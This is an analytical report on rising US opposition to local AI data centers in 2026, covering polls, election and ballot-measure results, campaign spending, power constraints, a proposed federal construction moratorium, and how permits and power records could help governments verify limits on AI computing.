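Journalists often report that seven in ten Americans oppose a data center near them, but credit different pollsters. Two surveys in the first half of 2026 each found 71% opposed.

Gallup (2026) surveyed 1,000 randomly chosen adults by telephone from March 2 to 18, with a margin of error of four percentage points. It asked whether they favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". 48% strongly opposed it, 23% somewhat opposed it and 27% favored it. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) calls this a May survey, probably because Gallup published the results that month.

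A second poll, by Heatmap Pro, the research arm of a climate news site, also found 71% opposed to a data center near where they live. TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* reported that 55% were strongly opposed. A third poll, by Decision Desk and SurveyMonkey, found 69% opposed, according to TechRadar (2026).

Other researchers found less opposition. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found 65% opposed, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) found 61%. The lowest figure, 46%, comes from a Public First poll in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026).

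| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults, by telephone | 71% | 27% |
| University of Virginia | Published June 17 | More than 3,200 adults | 65% | Under 20% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens, mostly online | 61% | 14% |
| Heatmap Pro | August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters, by text message and web | 75% | At most 25% |
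| Public First for ITIF | August 8–12 | 2,007 adults, online | 46% | 26% |

The results differ partly because the surveys offered different answers. In the Annenberg survey, 25% of people said they neither supported nor opposed a local data center, while only 3% of Gallup's respondents gave no opinion. Among people who took a side, 72% were opposed in Gallup's survey, 81% in Annenberg's and 64% in Public First's. Public First's figure is still the lowest, perhaps because it asked about data centers as one of ten kinds of development. Data centers ranked last of the ten, behind power plants.

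### How quickly opinion changed

Heatmap Pro's polling is the clearest measure of how voters' views have changed because it repeated the same question four times in a year. In August 2025, about 43% of voters supported a nearby data center and 42% opposed it, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Opposition reached 51% by February 2026, 71% by about May and 75% in August.

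Other researchers found the same trend. Annenberg recorded a rise from 49% to 61% in about four months. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults from July 20 to August 9. Half said data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38% in January. The share who said they were mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30% to 49%.

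Economic benefits were the industry's strongest point in January, when Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas* (2026) found that 25% of adults thought data centers were mostly good for local jobs and 15% thought they were mostly bad. By August, the "mostly bad" share had reached 24%.

Only 8% of opponents live near a data center, according to Fortune's *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (2026), and few people told pollsters they knew a lot about the subject, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026). Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, counted 445 counties with a local restriction by October 2026 and found no recorded project in 256 of them. People who formed their views from news coverage could change them again, though opinion moved in only one direction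 across four Heatmap surveys.

### What people object to, and what might change their minds

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports the reasons that members of a web panel gave in April, in their own words, for supporting or opposing the centers. Half of the opponents mentioned data centers' heavy use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned economic harm, such as higher utility bills, and a similar share mentioned quality of life. Among supporters, 55% named jobs and 13% named tax revenue.

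Electricity bills may matter less than political coverage suggests. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, calls electricity prices voters' main concern about data centers. But in Gallup's March survey, 73% of people who worried about energy supplies and prices opposed a local data center, compared with 65% of those who didn't. The gap was wider for worry about the quality of the environment, with 78% of those who worried opposed, compared with 52% of those who didn't. The two concerns also overlap, since a person who objects to a site's "energy use" may have both bills and the environment in mind.

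Poll answers also shift when a question describes a particular data center. *The opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that when Public First asked people to choose between hypothetical projects, water use was the critical factor, ahead of permanent jobs. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) reports that Heatmap's 2025 polling also found water and electricity use to be the most persuasive issues. Developers usually lead with jobs, but these results suggest that a design with little evaporative cooling could win more support than a promise of a few dozen permanent positions.

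Polls show broad agreement on what data centers should pay. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports that respondents to the Public First poll overwhelmingly supported making data centers pay their full electricity costs and giving residents a binding vote. VanderHart (2026) found that nearly 75% of Oregon voters oppose tax breaks for data centers.

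Two-thirds of Oregon voters back a temporary block on new AI data centers. In Ohio, 71% favor a temporary ban, according to an October poll by Bowling Green State University cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

The University of Virginia researchers asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000. Paying that to every resident of a median-sized county would cost about $240 million, or 2.4% of the $10 billion Meta announced for its Louisiana campus. By comparison, the settlement in Saline Township, Michigan, came to about $6,000 per resident, though the money went to public services. Because the survey question was hypothetical, respondents had good reason to name a high price and might accept less in a real negotiation. An analysis of Reddit discussions,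 *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), similarly describes public opinion as "conditional acceptance" shaped by costs and benefits, although Reddit users are not a representative sample.

### Who is on each side

Opponents of data centers include people who seldom campaign together. Rural residents object to losing farmland and to tax breaks for wealthy companies. Matthew Rodriguez, who co-founded a community group in El Paso, said data centers "felt like kicking rural Texas while they were down" (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Landowners who can sell to a developer often support the projects.

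Environmental groups had fought polluting projects for years before AI data centers arrived. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces part of the opposition to Black environmental organizers, whose concerns include pollution and utility costs. In Maryland, environmental groups pressed Governor Wes Moore for a statewide policy shortly before his re-election vote, according to *Maryland Under Pressure as Local Moratoriums Supercharge Opposition to Data Centers* (Azhar, 2026). State consumer advocates focus on utility bills and have taken their case to PJM and FERC.

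Some populist conservatives have joined them. In December 2025, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed letting local governments reject large data centers and keeping the centers' costs off other customers' bills. In February 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill on data centers and consumer electricity costs with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat.

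The supporters also cross party lines. Building trades unions want the construction work, utilities earn a profit on new plants and lines, and technology companies need the computing power. Manufacturers are more cautious because they also buy electricity. In the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026), an association official opposed a ban but said that the frustration behind it "does not come out of nowhere."

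The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan presents new data centers as part of a race with China. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, warns that the United States would lose its lead if they were blocked. This argument may not persuade many voters. Asked by Annenberg about AI's likely effect on US competition with China, more people gave negative answers than positive ones, by a margin of 38 points.

Democratic and Republican voters differ mainly in how strongly they oppose local data centers. In Gallup's survey, 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans opposed a data center in their area, but 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were strongly opposed. Members of Congress are further apart. Newsweek rated them from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), and on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Many Republican officials therefore support the data center industry, although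 most Republican voters don't want a data center nearby.

The local effects of data centers help explain why the division among voters is mild. Noise, a lower water table or a higher bill affects a household however it votes. Respondents from both parties used the words "water" and "power" most often when they explained their views to University of Virginia researchers.

### Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey in 2025

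Georgia elects the five commissioners who regulate its main private electric utility, Georgia Power. In November 2025, Democrats Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard each unseated a Republican commissioner, winning more than 60% of the vote. Both campaigned on electricity bills, and Ruddock describes data centers' effect on those bills as a flashpoint in the race.

Georgia Power's bills had risen mainly because customers were paying for expensive fuel and for two nuclear reactors that opened years late and billions of dollars over budget. Data centers were a reason to expect further increases, because the utility was asking to add about 10 GW of supply, mostly to serve them. Turnout also helped the Democrats, since Atlanta and other cities held municipal elections on the same day. The result is strong evidence that voters were angry about bills, but weaker evidence that they blamed data centers.

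In November 2026, Democrats kept those gains and won a third seat, which gave them control of the commission for the first time since 1996. Because Democrats won across the country that year, this result is also hard to attribute to one issue.

Abigail Spanberger, the Democratic candidate for governor of Virginia, said data centers should pay their fair share of energy costs, and she won by about 15 points. But the economy dominated the campaign, and federal job cuts had hit northern Virginia hard. Virginians have also elected a governor from the party that didn't hold the White House in all but one race since 1977.

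More direct evidence comes from a state legislative race in which John McAuliff, a Democrat, unseated a Republican after making data centers a central issue. The national mood also helped him, but few districts have more experience with data centers than his, which covers parts of Loudoun and Fauquier counties.

In New Jersey, Democrat Mikie Sherrill promised to freeze electricity rates and won by about 14 points. Bills there had jumped in June 2025, when higher prices from PJM's capacity auction took effect. PJM's market monitor attributes most of that auction's cost to data centers, so they plausibly contributed to voters' anger. Her opponent, Jack Ciattarelli, also campaigned on high bills but blamed the state's Democratic energy policies, so voters who thought bills were too high could still disagree about the cause.

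### The midterms of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long Republican control, on platforms that included hard-line positions on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that data centers mattered a great deal in the election. Reason cites exit polls in which a majority of voters called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time Newsweek published its analysis, 13 had records of promoting AI. In *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, Aronoff (2026) argues that data centers help explain a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district.

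However, only 3% of voters in an October NBC News poll named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. Operatives from both parties told the New York Post before the vote that messages against data centers were performing poorly. An analysis cited by Reason magazine found that Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't.

The exit polls and the NBC poll are compatible because a voter can call several issues a major factor but name only one as the most important. The advertising result has several possible explanations. *Reason* suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats gained little by attacking them. Alternatively, candidates in difficult races may have been more likely to use the issue.

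Newsweek's count of losing incumbents is weak evidence. If 80% of all House Republicans had booster records, about 12 of 15 chosen at random would be expected to have them, so the 13 boosters who lost would be unremarkable. A fair test would compare boosters with skeptics in equally competitive districts. Newsweek's Senate figure is weaker still. Newsweek counted three of the five defeated Republican senators (60%) as boosters, but only two had booster scores. The third, Senator Graham of South Carolina, had no score but received $4.5 million in AI-industry money.

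Larger forces explain much of the Democratic victory. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists the prices of groceries, housing and health care, the Iran war's effect on gasoline, and the usual midterm losses of the president's party. Even Garofalo, who works for an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate power, does not claim that data centers decided the result. They probably added to existing anger about prices, but how many votes they moved is unknown.

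### When voters decided on data centers directly

Local ballot questions are better evidence of what voters want, because they don't involve a candidate or a party. Miklian identified 42 questions specifically about data centers on November 3 ballots, in 39 jurisdictions across eight states. The side favoring restrictions won all of them, with 60.1% to 88.3% of the vote and a median of 77.2%.

| Type of question | Number | Result |
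|---|---|---|
| Binding bans, moratoria or conditions on developers | 26 | All approved |
| Binding permission for development or project deals | 6 | All rejected |
| Advisory support for restrictions | 3 | All approved |
| Advisory support for development | 7 | All rejected |

Trump won 29 of the 38 jurisdictions that Miklian could match with 2024 presidential results. Restrictions received 79.7% of the vote in Trenton, Ohio, where Trump had won 77.0% of the two-party vote, and 82.4% in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris had won 64.7%.

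Press counts differ slightly. Trapnell found 41 measures in ten states and one exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review for industrial developments, including data centers. Miklian probably left out the Harwood measure because it wasn't specific to data centers. Reason reports two losses among 41 measures.

The places that held votes aren't typical of the country. Residents usually petition for a ballot question where opposition is already organized, and Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures that Trapnell counted. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, supported ten successful charter amendments there. Organizers also wanted a statewide ban on data centers above 25 MW, which needed 413,487 signatures by July 1, but Ohio's November votes were all local. Still, selection alone is unlikely to explain such large margins in towns that otherwise disagree on so much.

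The November results continued a pattern. A majority of voters had favored tighter limits in all four local measures decided by August 11, according to Ballotpedia (2026). In one of them, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose to require a public vote on tax incentives, MultiState reports. This kind of restriction lets residents judge a deal's terms without banning data centers.

### How politicians changed their positions

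National leaders in both parties had recently promoted data centers. In January 2025, President Biden ordered federal agencies to make land available for AI data centers. In July 2025, President Trump ordered faster federal permits for them.

By 2026, many Democrats had moved toward restrictions on data centers. In February, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, who had signed the state's data center tax incentives in 2019, proposed a two-year pause on new ones. New York's governor first suggested that local governments should decide, then paused state permits. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, called for a pause in construction. Maine's next governor, Hannah Pingree, has also supported one, although the outgoing governor, a fellow Democrat, vetoed a pause in April.

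The change in Congress comes partly from new members. Senator-elect James Talarico of Texas wants the state to end its sales-tax exemption for data centers, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, supports a local moratorium near Ypsilanti and federal regulation. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Jon Husted, the Republican senator he defeated, "the face of data centers."

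Republican officials were more visibly divided. In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa urged Governor Greg Abbott to halt new projects until the legislature could act, and she won the governorship in November. According to Annenberg's account of its summer survey, Texas, like New York, was pausing permits for large data centers. Republicans outside the main data center states had less reason to take a side.

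The White House changed its position on who pays for data centers more than on whether to build them. In January 2026, Trump said technology companies must pay their own way, and in March several of them signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. But Trump continued to defend data centers and accused communities that block them of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar. That put him at odds with most Republican voters on local data centers, though closer to them on data centers in general.

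### Campaign money

The AI industry entered the 2026 campaign through a network called Leading the Future. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Ruddock reports that it spent millions of dollars on races from South Carolina to Arizona with little success. An affiliate, Build American AI, spent at least $2.54 million on television advertising and was especially active in Ohio, where Husted lost.

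In South Carolina, donations from the AI industry became a campaign issue. Democrat Annie Andrews ran advertisements calling the incumbent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won. Large donations may still have helped Graham despite the loss, since Republicans lost ground almost everywhere and the industry may have spent most on allies who were already in trouble.

Spending on the other side is harder to total because much of it isn't about data centers. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safety rules and competes with Leading the Future. The group is separate from the pollster Public First. Opponents of local data centers often worked through petitions and town meetings, which cost little.

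### Whether anger over sites weakens support for AI

Annenberg's survey offers the most direct test of whether anger over data centers is spreading to AI itself. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points between spring and summer, and if that anger were spreading, negative views of AI should have risen too. But the share of people who expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, a statistically insignificant change, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68%.

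People who had used AI many times in the past month were also less likely than nonusers to expect it to harm the country (29% compared with 54%). But they were almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60% compared with 64%).

The Public First poll, however, asked whether the country should build more data centers of different kinds, and people's answers changed when it named AI as the purpose.

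| Purpose | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% |
| Storing government data | 37% | 26% |
| Training AI models | 31% | 33% |

Seb Wride of Public First sees this as a sign of "growing concern about AI in general". Attitudes to AI seem to affect which data centers people accept. That is compatible with Annenberg's result, because dislike of AI can make some people oppose a site even if it didn't cause the recent rise in opposition. In the Public First poll, Republican voters supported building more AI-training data centers in the country by 46% to 24%, while Democratic voters opposed it by 41% to 29%. In other surveys, however, most Republicans opposed having one nearby.

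Some spillover may be under way. Americans have become more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the past year, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Annenberg's comparison covers only about four months, so it could miss a slow change. Opinion of AI was already poor, with more than twice as many people expecting harm as benefit.

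The evidence so far fits a limited effect. Anger over bills, water and land has turned voters against particular sites, tax breaks and payment terms, but it hasn't measurably reduced support for AI development itself. Better terms would probably win over some opponents, but others would remain, including the 22% of non-supporters in the University of Virginia survey who would accept only a payment above $1 million. That group is about 18% of everyone surveyed, too few to defeat a local project without allies.

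## What limits on electricity and land mean for control of frontier AI

Anger over data centers could slow AI's development, even though it hasn't measurably reduced public support for AI itself. Companies train frontier models, the most capable at a given time, at the largest computing sites. If they can't find land for those sites or power to run them, they will train bigger models later than planned. Some members of Congress want to use companies' dependence on these sites by halting construction until AI safeguards are in place.

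### How fast the largest sites are growing

The research group Epoch AI ranks AI data centers by IT power, which is the power their computing equipment needs, excluding cooling. The table combines current and planned figures from its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

| Site | State | November 2026 | When complete | Expected completion |
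|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Texas | 824 MW | Not in the top five | |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Not in the top three | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | New Mexico | Not in the top three | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | Louisiana | Not in the top three | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

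Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to its *AI energy use*. Computing has grown faster because newer chips do more work per watt. At these rates, computing at the largest site grows about 3.3-fold a year and power about 2.3-fold, so computing per watt must be rising by about 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI measures for AI hardware in general.

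If no site could use more power than today's largest, companies could still increase a site's computing capacity by about 40% a year by replacing old chips with new ones. Over three years, capacity at the largest site would grow 2.7-fold, compared with about 35-fold if the current trend continued.

As of 2025, the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's forecasts, projects that the largest runs will need several gigawatts by 2030. Developers can split a run between sites joined by fast fiber links, though this makes training harder to coordinate. A limit on the size of each campus would therefore slow training less than a limit on total capacity.

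### Electricity is cheap compared with delay

Suppose a company buys a server with eight AI chips for $300,000 and uses it for five years. The training server in the earlier example averages 8.4 kW, or about 9.6 kW with efficient cooling. At 9 cents per kWh, the estimated cost of power from an on-site gas plant, the server's electricity costs about $7,600 a year, or $38,000 over five years. That is about 11% of the combined cost of the server and its power. The share is smaller if the building and network are included.

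If electricity cost twice as much, the company would pay another $38,000 over the server's life. An unused server loses about $5,000 of its value every month, so a delay of seven and a half months would cost the company about as much. This is why developers accept expensive on-site power to open sooner.

A campus that averages 800 MW would hold about 84,000 of these servers, worth $25 billion, and each month of delay would waste about $420 million. Paying everyone in a median-sized county $10,000, the median price in the University of Virginia survey, would cost $240 million, the same as about 17 days of delay. The loss is smaller if the company can install the chips at another site, or hasn't bought them yet.

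AI's total power needs are also modest compared with the grid. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold worldwide as of 2025 would take about 30 GW, less than half of the 76 GW of new demand that the Duke University researchers found US grids could handle with brief cuts in use at peak hours. On this evidence, the United States has enough electricity for several more years of AI growth, and the companies can afford it.

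### Why power can still slow construction

Even well-funded developers can wait years for turbines and transmission lines. Epoch AI has argued that growth in the scale of training will slow because larger sites take longer to build. xAI built its first Colossus data center, which needs about 300 MW, in 122 days, but sites above 1 GW usually take several years.

Some of the largest projects have kept to their schedules or beaten them. In its analysis of building times, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site, then planned at more than 1.5 GW, in late 2029 or 2030. Its November ranking gives 2028. The developer Crusoe planned to reach 1.2 GW at Abilene in 2026. The site's 824 MW of IT power comes to about 1.15 GW with cooling and other overhead, using the ratio Epoch AI usually assumes.

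Power at the largest AI data center looks set to grow more slowly over the next two years. If it kept doubling every ten months, the largest site would have about 3.6 GW of IT power by spring 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest site by then to be Microsoft's Wisconsin campus, with less than 2.3 GW, which would mean doubling about every 16 months. However, Epoch AI counts only sites where construction has started, so a fast builder could still beat the forecast.

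Power is also one of several limits on the AI buildout. According to Epoch AI, spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a much faster buildout would require dramatic economic changes. Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded faster than the industry as a whole by renting computing from other companies, which hold most of it. They can keep doing so until their own share becomes large.

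The evidence suggests that the price of electricity barely affects the pace of frontier AI, but waiting to connect to the grid can slow it considerably. Local opposition affects the pace mainly when it adds months of delay that a developer can't avoid by building elsewhere.

### How much planned capacity falls under moratoria

New York's pause, the largest state moratorium, could affect up to roughly 6% of planned US capacity. Cleanview's 56 GW of projects with their own power supply made up about 30% of that capacity, so the total was about 187 GW. New York's grid operator had about 12 GW of requests from large loads. The pause affects less than this because the requests include factories and projects it exempts.

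Bisnow's figure of $10 billion in affected projects gives a lower estimate. If a data center costs about $10 billion per gigawatt before chips, the pause covers around 1 GW, or 0.5% of planned capacity.

Local pauses are harder to count. Miklian found 445 counties with some local restriction on data centers, 189 of which had a recorded project. Those 189 are about 6% of US counties, but they may hold a larger share of planned capacity, because opposition tends to form where developers want to build. Some of the restrictions only regulate noise or location, so they are not pauses. As a rough guess, state and local pauses together cover between 1% and 15% of planned US capacity. Adding up the megawatts planned in those 189 counties would narrow the range.

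The pressure is growing. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that at least 17 of the local measures voters passed in November were total bans.

A pause in Texas would matter far more than New York's. Developers have announced about 31 GW of capacity in Texas beyond what is already running, roughly a sixth of the national total. Liu and colleagues count at least nine states, including Texas, Georgia and New Mexico, with new Democratic governors who campaigned on pauses or restrictions.

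Few of these measures are likely to stop the sites that matter most to frontier AI over the next two years. The five largest planned sites are all under construction, and most states protect projects that have permits and have started building. Opponents have instead targeted the sites' power supply. The NAACP is suing over the turbines that serve Colossus 2, and the Sierra Club has joined a legal challenge to gas plants for Meta's Louisiana campus. In New Mexico, the nonprofit New Energy Economy is fighting Oracle's data center projects.

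### Whether projects move

A developer that loses one site often finds another nearby. Project Blue stayed near Tucson after the city refused to annex its land, and xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi. These moves take time, but they cause little delay nationally unless many neighboring states adopt limits at once.

There is less evidence that local opposition is driving US projects abroad. Uptime Intelligence has tracked more than 350 announced campuses above 100 MW since 2021. According to its *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), North America had 80% of the power planned in 2025 proposals. Those proposals came before most of the 2026 backlash, so next year's figures will be a better test.

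The Persian Gulf is the most likely alternative for very large sites. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a 1 GW Stargate cluster in Abu Dhabi, within a planned 5 GW campus. The region offers cheap energy, government money and little local power to block projects. But companies chose it before most Americans opposed local data centers, so the project is evidence that developers can build elsewhere, not that opposition drove them there. Developers also need US permission to export the chips.

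Some companies are looking to put computing in orbit. In November 2025, Google said it planned to launch two prototype satellites carrying AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. Satellites in suitable orbits get nearly constant sunlight and have no neighbors to object. But they must shed all their heat by radiation, which takes large panels, and they are hard to repair, so they won't replace gigawatt campuses soon.

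### The bill to halt construction

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York want Congress to stop data center construction nationwide. Unlike most local moratoria, their proposal makes AI safety a condition for resuming construction. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

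The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on March 25, would cover any site that develops or operates AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It would also cover sites above 20 MW with racks of at least 20 kW or liquid cooling, whatever they compute. A liquid-cooled supercomputer that models the weather could be covered if it drew enough power.

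The bill would ban companies from building or upgrading such sites from the day it became law, including work already under way. This is much stricter than New York's pause, because it would stop half-finished campuses such as Microsoft's in Wisconsin. The bill doesn't specify whether replacing old chips counts as an upgrade. If it does, existing sites would also lose the 40% yearly gain from better hardware.

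The halt has no end date. Congress would have to pass one or more laws that met three sets of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure they are safe and effective.
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and government policies prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centers don't raise consumers' bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only where affected communities can approve or reject them.

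The bill would also try to stop companies from moving abroad by banning exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. It would let the energy secretary issue subpoenas and inspect sites.

In June, Ocasio-Cortez introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, with the same terms. It had nine Democratic co-sponsors (Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)). The Associated Press judged in March that the proposal was unlikely to advance in either chamber (WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026)). Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers and could reintroduce them, but President Trump would almost certainly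 veto a moratorium.

### Arguments over a construction halt

The case for a halt rests on how few places can train the most advanced models. A gigawatt campus takes years to build, so a government can see it and stop it, whereas software is easy to copy and hide. A halt would also slow every US developer at once, so no company would fall behind its American rivals by stopping alone.

Critics object that construction is a poor proxy for danger. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the same data centers to experiment on, train and deploy models. A new data center might host a risky training run, a hospital's transcription service or both. The bill would block both uses at new sites, but a lab could still train a dangerous model at an existing one.

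Existing capacity is large compared with what one training run needs. The New Carlisle campus needs about 1.2 GW, including cooling, which is about 4% of the 30 GW that could power all AI chips sold as of 2025. During a halt, leading labs could rent computing power from other companies or move their own machines from serving customers to training. A halt might therefore affect ordinary users first and slow frontier training later.

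The bill's main safety condition, federal approval before companies release AI products, would also not cover powerful models that companies use only internally. A law aimed at preventing dangerous training would need to require a review before or during training, or limit the computing used to train one model.

The objection that computing would move to places with weaker rules is less convincing against this bill than against a state moratorium, because of its export ban. China is the main country that could build large sites without US chips, and it is far behind. Epoch AI estimates on its *AI data centers* page that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. But the ban would also push other countries to buy Chinese chips, and a long halt would give Chinese companies time to catch up.

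The bill wouldn't stop companies from buying chips during the pause. If they stored the chips and installed them all when the pause ended, computing capacity could jump within months, undoing part of the delay. But chips lose value quickly, so companies might not store many.

Developers have mostly supported slowing down only if others do too. The Senate bill cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Neither statement endorses a halt in the United States alone.

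AI safety advocates have generally asked for limits on training. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. A later statement, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Supporters of both could back a halt to data center construction as the most readily available way to slow AI development, but neither document calls for one.

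Combining AI safety with local grievances is also politically risky. Most opponents of data centers care about water, bills and noise, and companies can address those concerns with dry cooling, better contracts and payments. If they do, a coalition that depends on angry residents could break up while the safety problem remained. Limits written for safety would need support that doesn't depend on those grievances.

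### What permits and power contracts can reveal

Large data centers are hard to hide, which could help governments check compliance with limits on computing. Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and sometimes from drone or thermal images. It often counts the cooling equipment on the roof or the ground outside to work out how much heat the computers could produce. When it knows the type and number of chips, it can make a more reliable estimate by multiplying the number by the power each chip needs.

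Records from local disputes add detail. Air permits list turbines and their emissions, water applications show a site's peak demand, and power contracts state how many megawatts a customer expects to use and when. When a public agency holds these records, residents can sometimes get them through a public records request, as The Oregonian tried to do in The Dalles. Liu and colleagues report that Amazon has stopped circulating nondisclosure agreements about pending projects. This should make some plans visible earlier.

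A government could learn more about data centers than an outside researcher could. Utilities have exact meter readings, and the permitting bill the Senate passed in November would make them report electricity sold to data centers separately, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). A site's load over time is also a clue to whether it is used for training or inference, because training draws steadier power.

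Power data have serious limits as a check on AI development:

| What a limit would need to establish | Why power records fall short |
|---|---|
| Exact computing capacity | About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value |
| Computing over time | New chips get about 40% more work from each watt every year |
| What the machines are doing | Training, research and ordinary services can share a building |
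| Who is using the site | Owners rent out capacity |
| Total capacity | Sites below 100 MW are hard to find |

If Epoch AI estimates that a site has 1,000 MW of IT power, the true figure could easily be between about 710 and 1,400 MW. An inspector relying on such estimates could catch a company that built twice its allowance but would probably miss one that exceeded it by 20%. Meter readings would solve that problem for sites on the grid. Off-grid sites don't appear in utility records, so inspectors would need to track gas deliveries or install their own meters.

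A fixed limit on power would allow more computing each year as chips became more efficient. To hold computing constant, regulators would have to cut the allowed power by about 29% a year or count chips directly.

A limit on one developer's computing would also require knowing who uses each data center, since the power contract may not name the user. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the first Colossus data center and Anthropic as its user. And a developer could spread a training run across several rented sites, none of which would look unusual on its own.

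The Sanders bill would require quarterly reports on each site's water, energy, emissions, noise, jobs and subsidies, but not its chips or training runs. Adding those two items would make the reports far more useful for controlling AI. Inspectors would still need access to the computers, or to records from them, to find out what the chips had done.

### The federal push to build faster

The Trump administration, by contrast, is trying to make data centers easier to build. In July 2025, the president signed the executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), which told agencies to speed up reviews for sites with more than 100 MW of new demand and to offer federal land. That month, the Energy Department named four of its own sites for AI data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. The executive order binds federal agencies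 but can't change state law.

Congress has since passed a broader law, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which Trump signed on December 3, 2026. It limits lawsuits over permits and the length and scope of some environmental reviews (Geman, 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*). It also protects permits that agencies have already issued and expands federal authority over large transmission projects. The expanded transmission authority could help AI developers most because the wait for lines is one of the main delays for large sites, but new lines will still take years.

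The law also includes terms that consumer advocates wanted. Edwards reports that the Senate's version directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Senator Martin Heinrich co-wrote the bill. His office, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, said data centers could pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, around $35 billion more than under current policy. The actual amount will depend on rules that regulators haven't written yet.

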